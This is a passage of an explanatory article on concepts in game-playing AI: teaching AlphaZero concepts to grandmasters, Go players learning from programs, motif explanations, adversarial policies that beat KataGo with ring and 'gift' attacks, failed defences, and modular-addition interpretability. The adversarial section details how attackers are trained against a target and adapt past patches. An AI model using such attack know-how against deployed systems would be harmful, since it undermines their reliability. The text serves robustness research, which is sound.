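Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to say what these two puzzles have in common. To help interpret the concept, they built a graph of statistical links between discovered concepts and human ones. In this graph, the concept is strongly linked to space and to recapturing pieces. But the graph contains 29% of all possible links, so a link to a human concept is not very informative.

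### Teaching four grandmasters

The four participants, named in the preprint's acknowledgements, were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Kramnik had already studied AlphaZero's games as a co-author of the earlier work on its chess knowledge. Each participant worked at home on three or four concepts, which differed between players.

The players first spent two hours choosing moves in four puzzles per concept. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, without any description of the concept. Finally, they spent two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first or last stage at random. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's notes gave the wrong reasons for it.

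| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

The journal article lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would match a last-stage score of 7 out of 16 but not 7 out of 15. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

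Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call the result statistically significant. The standard error measures how much the average would typically vary if someone repeated the study with similar concepts. The reported average matches the 11 more puzzles that players solved over 13 concepts, but the reported standard error can't be right.

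Each concept's change is a whole number of puzzles, and the 13 changes must add up to 11. The pattern with the smallest spread that fits the published counts has two concepts falling by one puzzle, three staying level, three rising by one and five rising by two. The squares of these changes add up to 25. Subtracting 13 times the squared average leaves 15.7, and dividing that by 12 gives a variance of 1.31. The standard error of the average change is therefore at least the square root of 1.31/13, or about 0.32.

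With a standard error of 0.12, the average gain would be seven standard errors above zero and very unlikely to be due to chance. With a standard error of 0.32, it is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15 to 1.5 puzzles per concept. That would still be significant by the usual standard, but only under the most favourable pattern. If scores had risen by four puzzles on one concept and fallen by two on another, the result would not be significant. If we count only whether scores rose or fell on each concept, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as eight rises and two falls about 11% of the time. The individual answers are private, so outsiders cannot calculate the exact figure. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is modest.

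### Other explanations for the improvement

The study had no control group. Nobody solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, or after seeing lines for unrelated concepts. Some of the gain could therefore come from practice with this kind of puzzle, or from priming, since a player who has spent an hour with AlphaZero's solutions might simply look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise the possibility of priming, but argue that top players already search for unobvious ideas and would be harder to prime. A second group that studied equally strange solutions from other concepts could have tested for priming and shown whether players learned a particular concept or a general taste for AlphaZero's style.

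Marking by AlphaZero's own move causes a different problem, because someone who learns to choose that move can score higher without playing any better. In one puzzle, a grandmaster wanted to move the king or play the rook to a different square, and according to the preprint itself, many other moves were just as viable. In another, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. The grandmaster objected that several other moves also kept the draw while giving a human opponent chances to go wrong, and that AlphaZero's choice was the worst of them in practice.

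The draw also shows that an unfamiliar move need not involve an unfamiliar concept, since players who understand a position the same way can choose different moves if they have different goals. AlphaZero trained against an opponent as strong as itself, and its training did not reward it for winning quickly or setting traps. People play under time limits against opponents who get tired and make mistakes.

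Participants did not learn every concept they were taught. One concept seemed to involve gaining space while a pawn or more behind. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move for it before the teaching but missed one afterwards, preferring to judge the position by the material at stake. In the last stage, some participants mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another.

The results also can't show what share of AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts people could learn, because the first filter would have removed any that only a network as strong as AlphaZero can use. The study does provide a handful of plans that the world's best players usually missed and seem to have partly learned from a few examples.

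### Move 37 and what Go players learned

AlphaGo played move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, before any of these methods existed. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone. According to David Silver of DeepMind, in recollections published in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo made it on the fifth, and some observers thought the person placing stones for AlphaGo had made a mistake.

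*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo put the probability of a human choosing the move at 1 in 10,000. Most moves that people almost never play are bad, so the low probability supports the idea of a machine-unique concept only when combined with the move's strength. The estimate also doesn't show whether the move came from a concept in the network or from search. Nobody has isolated a concept in AlphaGo's activations that produced the move, which is what Schut and colleagues tried to do for chess.

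Silver also describes how AlphaGo Zero, a later version trained without human games, rediscovered joseki, the standard sequences for playing in a corner of the board. People had developed these over centuries, and AlphaGo Zero found them during 40 days of training. It then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study and play. This is a developer's recollection, but it fits the findings in chess, where AlphaZero developed many human concepts as it became strong and also plays in ways that grandmasters find unnatural.

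The world's top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, lost 3–0 to a version of AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". If he was right, players should have had much to learn from strong programs once everyone could use them.

Go players do seem to have learned from deep-learning programs. In one study summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, Choi and colleagues found that the quality of players' decisions had been fairly stable until a free program based on deep learning came out in 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off about two points higher in under two years. Younger players gained more than older ones. *Computers and chess masters* also reports a study by Shin and colleagues, who found that Go players in the Korean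 army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did, so the programs probably caused the improvement.

A 2023 study by Shin and colleagues examined whether players were also playing in new ways. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that human games from 2018 to 2021 showed a marked increase in original opening play and better moves. Greater novelty was associated with better decisions, which suggests that players were not just departing from tradition at random.

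These findings cover far more people than the chess study, but they are weaker evidence about concepts. A player who memorises a program's opening will play new and better moves for a while without understanding them. Researchers also usually judge a Go move by a strong program's estimate of the chances of winning, so copying such programs raises the score almost by definition. The grandmasters in the chess study had to choose moves in positions they had not seen, which is a better test of understanding.

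*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* notes that some shifts in Go opening play look less "alien" in light of the game's long history. Opening fashions had changed before, and a move that shocks one generation may resemble one that an earlier generation played.

### Explaining engine moves with reusable motifs

A concept vector comes with example positions but no description. People have described some of AlphaZero's habits just by studying its games, such as advancing a pawn on the edge of the board to restrict the enemy king. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, October 2026) describes BinProp, an automatic way to produce such descriptions that doesn't need access to an engine's activations.

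BinProp prompts a language model to write short programs that each check a chess position for one yes-or-no property, called a motif. It tests every motif on 100,000 positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning for the player to move and 100,000 that it evaluates as losing. For example, the player to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a gap of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps motifs with a gap of more than one percentage point, unless they largely duplicate a better one. After 100 proposals, each of the eight language models tested had between 11 and 44 motifs.

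To explain why Stockfish prefers one move to another, BinProp generates likely continuations after both and picks motifs that tend to hold after the better move but not after the weaker one. Press and Golubev then check each motif on 24 unseen positions. Eight follow the better move, eight follow the weaker one, and eight follow the better move and a later mistake that loses the advantage. The motif should hold only in the first eight. Its score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

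The last group reveals superficial explanations. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" may separate the first two groups perfectly, but the pawn will often still be there after the later mistake. Language models often proposed motifs like this when they worked without BinProp. The table gives average scores for four of the models over 100 test positions in each game.

| Language model | Chess, direct | Chess, BinProp | Go, direct | Go, BinProp |
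|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% | 15.9% | 31.4% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% | 19.0% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.5% | 25.4% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% | 24.5% | 30.0% |

BinProp improved the scores of all eight models in both games, but the absolute scores are hard to interpret. A rule that answered yes or no at random for each position would average about 35%, because random answers rarely fail completely on any group of related positions. A real motif often gives the same answer for every position in a group and then scores zero. The scores are therefore better for ranking explanations than for measuring how much of a move each one explains.

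The motifs carry some information about chess. Press and Golubev built simple evaluators from sets of ten motifs, and those from higher-scoring sets agreed with Stockfish's choice of move more often (correlation 0.66). Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with direct ones and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 responses. The 95% confidence interval is 48.5% to 70.9%, so the players may have had no real preference.

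Much of the shortfall in the scores came from choosing the wrong motif when a suitable one was available. When Press and Golubev used the test answers to pick the best motif that any of the eight models had selected for each position, the average rose to 66%. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that Stockfish relies on ideas outside the human vocabulary.

High scores also cannot show that an engine uses human concepts. Press and Golubev say that their score does not measure whether a motif reproduces the engine's internal reasoning. Language models trained on human writing proposed the motifs, and most of the motifs involve familiar ideas such as material, passed pawns and the bishop pair. A few are odder, including one that counts only the pieces on a central block of 16 squares. This motif is not a standard chess idea, but it is easy to state and helps separate winning positions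 from losing ones. However, a language model invented it, and nothing in the study indicates that Stockfish uses it.

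## Superhuman Go programs that miss a shape amateurs can see

The AlphaZero study looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and chess players lack. In the best-known example from Go, a program far stronger than any person seems to lack a human concept. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The opponent wins by capturing a large ring of stones that KataGo could easily have saved. It otherwise plays so weakly that it loses to beginners.

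### Groups, liberties and capture

In Go, two players, Black and White, place stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour connected along the grid lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of the board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the whole group and removes it from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, which means the opponent can capture it on the next move.

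A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because the opponent can't fill both at once. When two groups without two eyes surround each other, the players race to fill each other's liberties, which are the empty points next to a group. The group with more liberties usually survives, so players need to count them from their first games. The count works the same way for every shape, so a player counts each empty point next to a ring-shaped group once.

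### How the attack unfolds

The attacker first places a small group in an area that KataGo is likely to control. KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a closed ring. The attacker then builds a looser wall around the ring and fills the ring's liberties one by one. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside, which has few liberties and no good way to gain more, but it plays elsewhere until the ring is lost. The attacker must also hold enough of the rest of the board for this capture to decide the game.

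Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author of the study, won a game this way as White against KataGo at 100,000 visits per move. By move 36, he had a small group in the upper right of the board. By move 95, Black's best move was to fill the gap in the ring, so completing the ring was not itself a mistake. By move 122, he had surrounded the ring, but KataGo still had time to defend. By move 210, none of the black stones in that area could escape, and KataGo resigned.

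When KataGo loses to the trained attacker, it typically forecasts that it has a better than 99% chance of winning for most of the game. The forecast often collapses only one move before the capture, long after the last chance to save the ring.

### Training a player to beat one opponent

An adversarial policy is a player trained only to make one particular opponent lose. KataGo learned mainly by self-play, with a network and a tree search similar to AlphaZero's. Wang and colleagues trained a new, much smaller network by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. They used only the new network's moves as training data so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

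They also changed the tree search. In self-play, a program is its own opponent, so it can use its own network to predict both players' moves. The attacker's search instead used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This requires being able to run KataGo on any position, which anyone with a copy of the program can do, but it doesn't require access to the weights.

An attacker with random initial weights would lose nearly every game to full-strength KataGo and so learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained it against an early version of KataGo that did no search. Whenever the attacker won often enough, they switched to a later version or allowed KataGo more search, up to 131,072 visits per move.

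Their first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, an area does not count as a player's territory if enemy stones remain in it. The attacker secured one corner and scattered stones through KataGo's area. KataGo passed without removing those stones, and the attacker then passed too, which ended the game. After its last move before passing, KataGo predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, but it lost by an average of 86. The attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search but failed once KataGo searched 32 positions per move.

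Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the first attacker lost every game against it. They then trained a new attacker against the patched program, which it beat by using the ring. The new attacker won all 1,048 test games when the patched KataGo used no search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when it used 4,096 visits. Against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, it won 97.3% of 1,000 games. The researchers estimate that with 128 visits, KataGo is already stronger than any person.

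Training this attacker took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, which Wang and colleagues estimated was just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) revised the estimate for KataGo upward, which lowers the share to about 10%. The attack took far less computing than training a stronger Go program would, but still more than most amateurs could afford.

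### How much more search helps

A tree search can correct a network's mistaken evaluation if it looks far enough ahead to see the capture. More search helped KataGo, but it still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move and 72% of 50 with ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on a fast home computer. With only 50 games, the true loss rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

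Wang and colleagues also studied ten positions from games against an earlier, weaker version of the attacker. In each, KataGo had one last chance to win but played the wrong move after 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them.

The final attacker, which had trained against more search, set deeper traps. In 25 of its wins against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's decisive mistake came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins against weaker search. The researchers also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits and had it search each one with a billion visits, but it chose a losing move in all five.

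These results show that the problem is in the network. The search spends most of its visits on moves that the network rates highly. If the network rates the ring as safe in nearly every position, the search is likely to spend few visits on moves that would save it.

### Weak players and other programs

The attacker beats KataGo but is a weak Go player. One of the study's co-authors, a novice, beat it twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. Wang and colleagues also ran it for a month on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. The test was slightly unfair to the attacker, because its search still modeled its opponents as KataGo. But it won less often against versions of KataGo it had not trained against, so an accurate model of human opponents would probably not have made it a strong player.

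Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a beginner would expect to win no games, and the attacker was again predicting the moves of a program other than the one it was playing. In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 forum post that explains the study, KataGo's developer, David Wu, reports that Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, MiniGo, all badly misjudged the ring positions he tested on them. The low win rates therefore probably reflect the difficulty of steering an unfamiliar program into the trap more than any resistance to it.

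Pelrine learned the attack by studying the attacker's games and then used it without a computer. He won 14 of 15 games against an independent KataGo bot that was the strongest on KGS at the time. He won another game after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that should make a professional almost certain to beat any opponent. By move 141 of that game, his wall around the ring had many weaknesses, and the bot could easily have saved its stones but didn't. He also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other players have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

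The ring attack is a strategy that a person can understand, remember and apply to new positions, unlike most adversarial examples for image classifiers, whose changes are often too faint for people to use. Carrying it out still takes a skilled player. The forum post puts Pelrine at sixth dan amateur, roughly equal to an international master in chess.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, after the first reports of the attack, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of the program's self-play games to start from positions with a ring, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the retrained KataGo at 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained their attacker for a further 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

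Tseng and colleagues tested this defence over a longer period, along with two others. They retrained the attacker each time, because a defence that stops only known attacks gives little protection against an opponent who can adapt. The table lists their main results. Compute is the attacker's total training as a share of its target's, including the training of any earlier attacker it started from.

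| Target | Attacker | Target's visits | Attacker's wins | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Network after nine rounds | Final attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
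| Network after nine rounds | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Network after nine rounds | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The first two KataGo versions in the table show how specific the defence was. In February 2024 the developer added positions from the attack on the December network to KataGo's training. That attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits then fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues trained an older ring attacker for just 293 more GPU-days against the May network, and it learned to build a larger, oblong ring and won most of its games. Pelrine copied this attack too, and beat the December network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

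For the second defence, in each of nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo to beat the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the new KataGo. While KataGo was training, 18% of its games were against the attacker and the rest were self-play. KataGo learned to beat each attacker in most games when it could search at least 16 positions, and it could still beat the earlier ones. The next attacker usually changed the ring's size or position, or the shape of the small group inside, and often won again.

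The fresh attacker in the table was trained against the final network but not the eight before it. It started from an early checkpoint that did not yet use rings, but it still learned a ring attack. It leaves many of its own stones in atari around an elongated ring, and KataGo could save itself by capturing almost any of them. The attacker's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo used 4,096 visits, so the nine rounds did provide some protection. Training the nine defences also took surprisingly little computing, about one-eighteenth of what the nine attackers took.

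The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board. Tseng and colleagues trained it from scratch on its own self-play games. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and with 65,536 visits it won two of three games against professionals. It lost 78% of its games to an attacker retrained against it. The original attacker had never played a transformer and still won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits.

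That attacker had received more than four times as much training as the transformer, mostly while learning to beat KataGo. The further training against the transformer took 409 GPU-days, compared with 563 for the transformer itself. The result is therefore weaker evidence than those in the other rows that such attacks take little compute, but it shows that changing the architecture did not remove the weakness.

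### The gift attack

One of Tseng and colleagues' attackers beat KataGo without a ring. Like the fresh ring attacker, it started from an early checkpoint that did not use rings. It trained against the December 2023 network and won 91% of games against that network at 512 visits.

The trick relies on a rule in most versions of Go that forbids moves that would recreate an earlier position, because otherwise a game could go on forever. The attacker sets up a situation in which KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones. KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but doing so would repeat an earlier position, so the move is illegal. The attacker uses the extra turn to save a group it would otherwise have lost.

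The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with this rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. A person could avoid the loss just by connecting the two stones.

More search is a much better defence against the gift than against the ring. The gift attacker's win rate fell sharply above 1,024 visits, probably because the loss comes only a few moves after the mistake and the attacker can't delay it. The ring attacker can put many moves between the mistake and the capture. Pelrine could reproduce the gift attack only when KataGo used a single visit. The gift attacker won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network, which had trained on positions from the gift attack, although the researchers do not report retraining the attacker for another attempt.

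### How a network might miscount around a ring

David Wu proposed the most detailed explanation of the ring attack. In a convolutional network like KataGo's, each layer computes the numbers for a point from the previous layer's numbers for that point and its immediate neighbours, so information moves across the board one point per layer. To count the liberties of a long group, the network could keep running totals that travel along the stones in both directions. If a total of three reaches a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own, the network passes a total of four to the west.

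This works for a straight line of stones or a group with branches, because each total reaches an end. A ring has no end, so a total can keep going round and count the same liberties again. If the ring has eight liberties, the total would be eight after one lap and 16 after two. The network would then treat a ring in serious danger as a group with plenty of liberties.

A comment in the same discussion describes two rules the network could learn for counting a group's liberties. The first counts every empty point next to the group. The second adds up the liberties found by moving from stone to stone without turning back, with a correction for points that the group touches from several sides. The second is easier to compute because it needs no record of which stones it has already visited. The two rules give different answers mainly for large rings, which Wu estimates matter in fewer than one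 in 1,000 ordinary games, so training would have put little pressure on the network to learn the first, more general rule. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are common and small enough for a few layers to cover, so the network can learn those separately.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from small edits to the board. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement usually disappeared when he broke the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded. The forum poster had doubted that liberty counting fully explained the misjudgement, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside it. Wu replied that KataGo's success on those problems supports his explanation, since they contain no large ring.

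Tseng and colleagues found something similar in their transformer. They constructed a ring position that Black is winning on an 11-by-11 board. With 512 visits, the transformer gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. After they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White 1.7%. With 2,048 visits, it also evaluated the original position correctly.

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a ring and one without. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but a few channels (sets of activations with one value for each point on the board) differed strongly in layer 26. Training KataGo on ring positions changed the same channels in a similar way. This suggests that the network begins to process rings differently at layer 26, but it doesn't show that those channels contain a liberty count.

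These findings are stronger evidence that rings matter than that the network counts their liberties twice, since a network that had never learned to evaluate rings might make the same mistakes. Wu is more than 70% confident only in the broader account, that convolution and a shortage of examples together explain most of the problem.

### Which causes the defences rule out

The vision transformer also has the weakness, so convolution is not necessary for it. A deeper transformer might do better, but Tseng and colleagues give a reason to doubt that depth is the main problem. If the transformer had too few layers to take in the whole board, it should cope much better on small boards, but it still lost to ring attacks on 13 by 13 boards.

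Architecture may still affect how serious the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared an ordinary convolutional network with one that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. Each network played Wang and colleagues' attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The ordinary network lost 70.44% of these games and the mixed one lost 23.91%.

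This improvement is probably smaller than it looks, because nobody retrained the attacker against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also lost few games until they retrained the attacker against it. The mixed network was still far from judging rings reliably. Ju and colleagues had each network predict who would own the disputed stones, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and measured the average squared error. The error fell from 2.58 to 1.07, but predicting 0 for every stone would give an error of only 1.

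Because convolution can't be the only cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces opponents with the same habits and blind spots. If it never tries to capture a large ring, it won't learn that its own rings can be captured. Wang and colleagues' attacker avoided this problem by playing against KataGo, whose judgements it did not share.

Ju and colleagues' comparison is also evidence against self-play being the only cause, although they did not design it to test this. Their two networks for the 19-by-19 board learned from a million games between strong human players, and the ordinary one still lost most of its games from ring positions. The relevant similarity between human games and self-play games is that large, vulnerable rings are rare in both.

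Rarity is therefore the explanation that fits the most evidence, but training on a small supply of ring positions hasn't fixed the problem. KataGo trained on them for more than a year before May 2024, and its successors kept losing to new kinds of ring. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular shapes without learning a rule that covers all of them. Training on a much wider variety of rings might produce such a rule, and Wang and colleagues think it plausible that, with enough training, the attack would take too much compute to find.

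The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. That month the KataGo project began releasing stronger networks with a larger architecture. Tseng and colleagues did not test those, so their results can't show whether the versions from 2025 and 2026 still lose this way.

A language model that plays Go also has trouble with liberties. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) tested it on pairs of positions in which the same move leaves a group in atari in one position but not in the other. The model got both right in only 14.6% of pairs, and in 58.1% it answered "atari" for both. It may have reacted to the general look of a group with few liberties without counting them. This failure is much more basic than KataGo's, and it shows only that a model can play Go without reliably counting liberties.

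### A missing concept or a gap in the data

Tseng and colleagues describe the programs as failing to represent a feature that amateurs easily learn. On this reading, the ring belongs to H−M, the set of concepts that people have and machines lack. The main argument for this reading is that people and programs generalise differently, and having a concept partly means being able to recognise new examples of it. The attacks are almost the same to a person, and someone who can stop one could almost certainly stop them all. KataGo's retrained networks learned to stop one attack, then lost to another with a differently shaped group in the middle.

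The opposing view is that KataGo has the concept of a liberty and applies it wrongly in a rare case. It could hardly play so well without something close to a liberty count, and its evaluations return to normal when the ring is broken. Its evaluations of ring positions also began to improve within two months after ring games were first added to its training. Many people learn about liberties from a verbal definition, which covers rings, while KataGo had to learn a rule from the results of games that almost never contained a ring.

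Other weaknesses of Go programs fit the second view. The professional who beat Tseng and colleagues' transformer got ahead by playing the Flying Dagger, a notoriously difficult corner opening. Early versions of KataGo also misplayed it until the developer added positions from it to the training games. The transformer's training didn't include those positions. A fixed sequence like this is much easier to patch than the ring, which can take many forms.

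Ladders are a closer comparison, because in a ladder one player chases a group across the board in a zigzag, and whether the group escapes depends on what lies in its path. Human players learn this early, but ladders are hard for networks. Ju and colleagues trained a small extra output on each of their networks to predict whether the group would escape. Half of the groups escaped, and the predictions were right 59.15% of the time for the ordinary network and 80.01% for the mixed one. KataGo's developer dealt with ladders partly by adding information about them to the network's input. As with the ring, people can follow a short rule stone by stone, but the rule requires information from across the board.

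The two readings differ partly over how much a network must get right before it counts as having a concept. A definition that requires correct answers on every possible shape would also exclude many human concepts, since people make mistakes on unusual cases too. But KataGo's errors on rings are large and consistent, and an opponent can cause them on purpose. KataGo probably learned a concept that matches liberties on almost every ordinary board but departs from them on large rings. People have knowledge about ring positions that the program lacks.

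The forum post raised the question of whether KataGo had one or two errors that further training could remove, or so many that a new attack would always be possible. Most of the later attackers found rings again, but this is weak evidence that KataGo has few other weaknesses, because most of them started from an attacker that already used rings. Of the two that started from the early checkpoint without rings, one discovered a ring attack and the other discovered the gift. Two attackers are too few to estimate how many other weaknesses remain. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody who had used KataGo to study and practise since 2019 had discovered either of their attacks, so long use by experts is poor evidence that a program has no such gaps.

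### Whether to call these programs superhuman

The forum post argues that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the best ones. It compares the ring attack to ordinary preparation. A chess player who uses a computer to find a flaw in an opponent's favourite opening still gets credit for the win. Pelrine had to understand the strategy and apply it to positions he had never seen, just as he would have if a human had taught it to him.

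One commenter found this misleading because a program discovered the strategy using a lot of computing power and unlimited access to KataGo. The commenter argued that if someone could query a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a weakness, it would be unclear who had really beaten him. The author replied that Carlsen probably has no weakness that a much weaker player could exploit, and that even a flaw simple enough to describe would take another top grandmaster to use.

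Much of the disagreement comes from treating strength as a single number. Ratings such as Elo assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. According to a comment by one of the study's co-authors, a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would have an Elo rating of about 3,245, among the top 250 in the world. The attacker won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo, which is stronger than any person, but the same co-author, who describes himself as a weak amateur, beat the attacker.

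Tseng and colleagues propose a separate standard for a program's worst games. They call a program "human-robust" if an observer who knows everything about a game could find no points where a person of ordinary skill, without knowing how the game will turn out, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better than the program. None of the programs they tested meets this standard, because an amateur could take over at the right moment and capture the group inside the ring. Yet KataGo's December 2023 network is superhuman in normal play. With only 64 visits per move, it has an estimated rating of 3,951, while the highest rating any human had reached at the time was 3,877. An opponent who knows about the ring can still make it play worse than an amateur.

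## How networks add numbers

Some networks that do arithmetic are small enough to trace almost completely, which nobody has done for the way KataGo judges a group of stones. In modular addition, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed limit, the modulus, much as ten o'clock plus five hours is three o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. Without being taught the method, it learned to add by turning numbers into angles.

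### Adding with waves

Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers from 0 to 112 and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

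The trained network places the numbers on a circle. For a frequency *k*, each step from one number to the next turns the point by an angle *w* = 2π*k*/113, and the network stores the number *a* as cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). It then combines the two numbers using the identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*).

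Finally, it scores every candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), adds the scores from several frequencies, and picks the candidate with the highest total. A cosine has its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the top score at every frequency. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the network needs no separate rule for remainders. Adding 55 and 71 gives 126, which is at the same point on the circle as 13.

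For example, 3 + 5 is 8, which equals 1 modulo 7. With *k* = 1, the two products in the first identity are 0.20 and −0.42, and subtracting the second from the first gives 0.62, the cosine for 8. The table shows each candidate's score at frequencies 1, 2 and 3.

| Candidate *c* | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
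| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

The three waves peak together only at 1. With a single wave, the right answer would still score highest, but by a much smaller margin. Modulo 113, a wave with *k* = 1 gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.998, a difference that a little noise could hide. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied mainly used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

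### Checking the method by removing parts

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights and activations rose and fell regularly as the input numbers increased. They then fitted the predicted formulas to each stage of the network. A weighted sum of the five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the output scores, and 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a formula with a single frequency.

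A close fit could still miss what the network depends on, so the researchers also removed or replaced parts of the network. The table gives the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, after each change. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
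| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions that carry their sines and cosines to the output | 0.00000012 |
| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores also increased the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These tests go further than most of the evidence from chess because they show that the network depends on the waves and little else.

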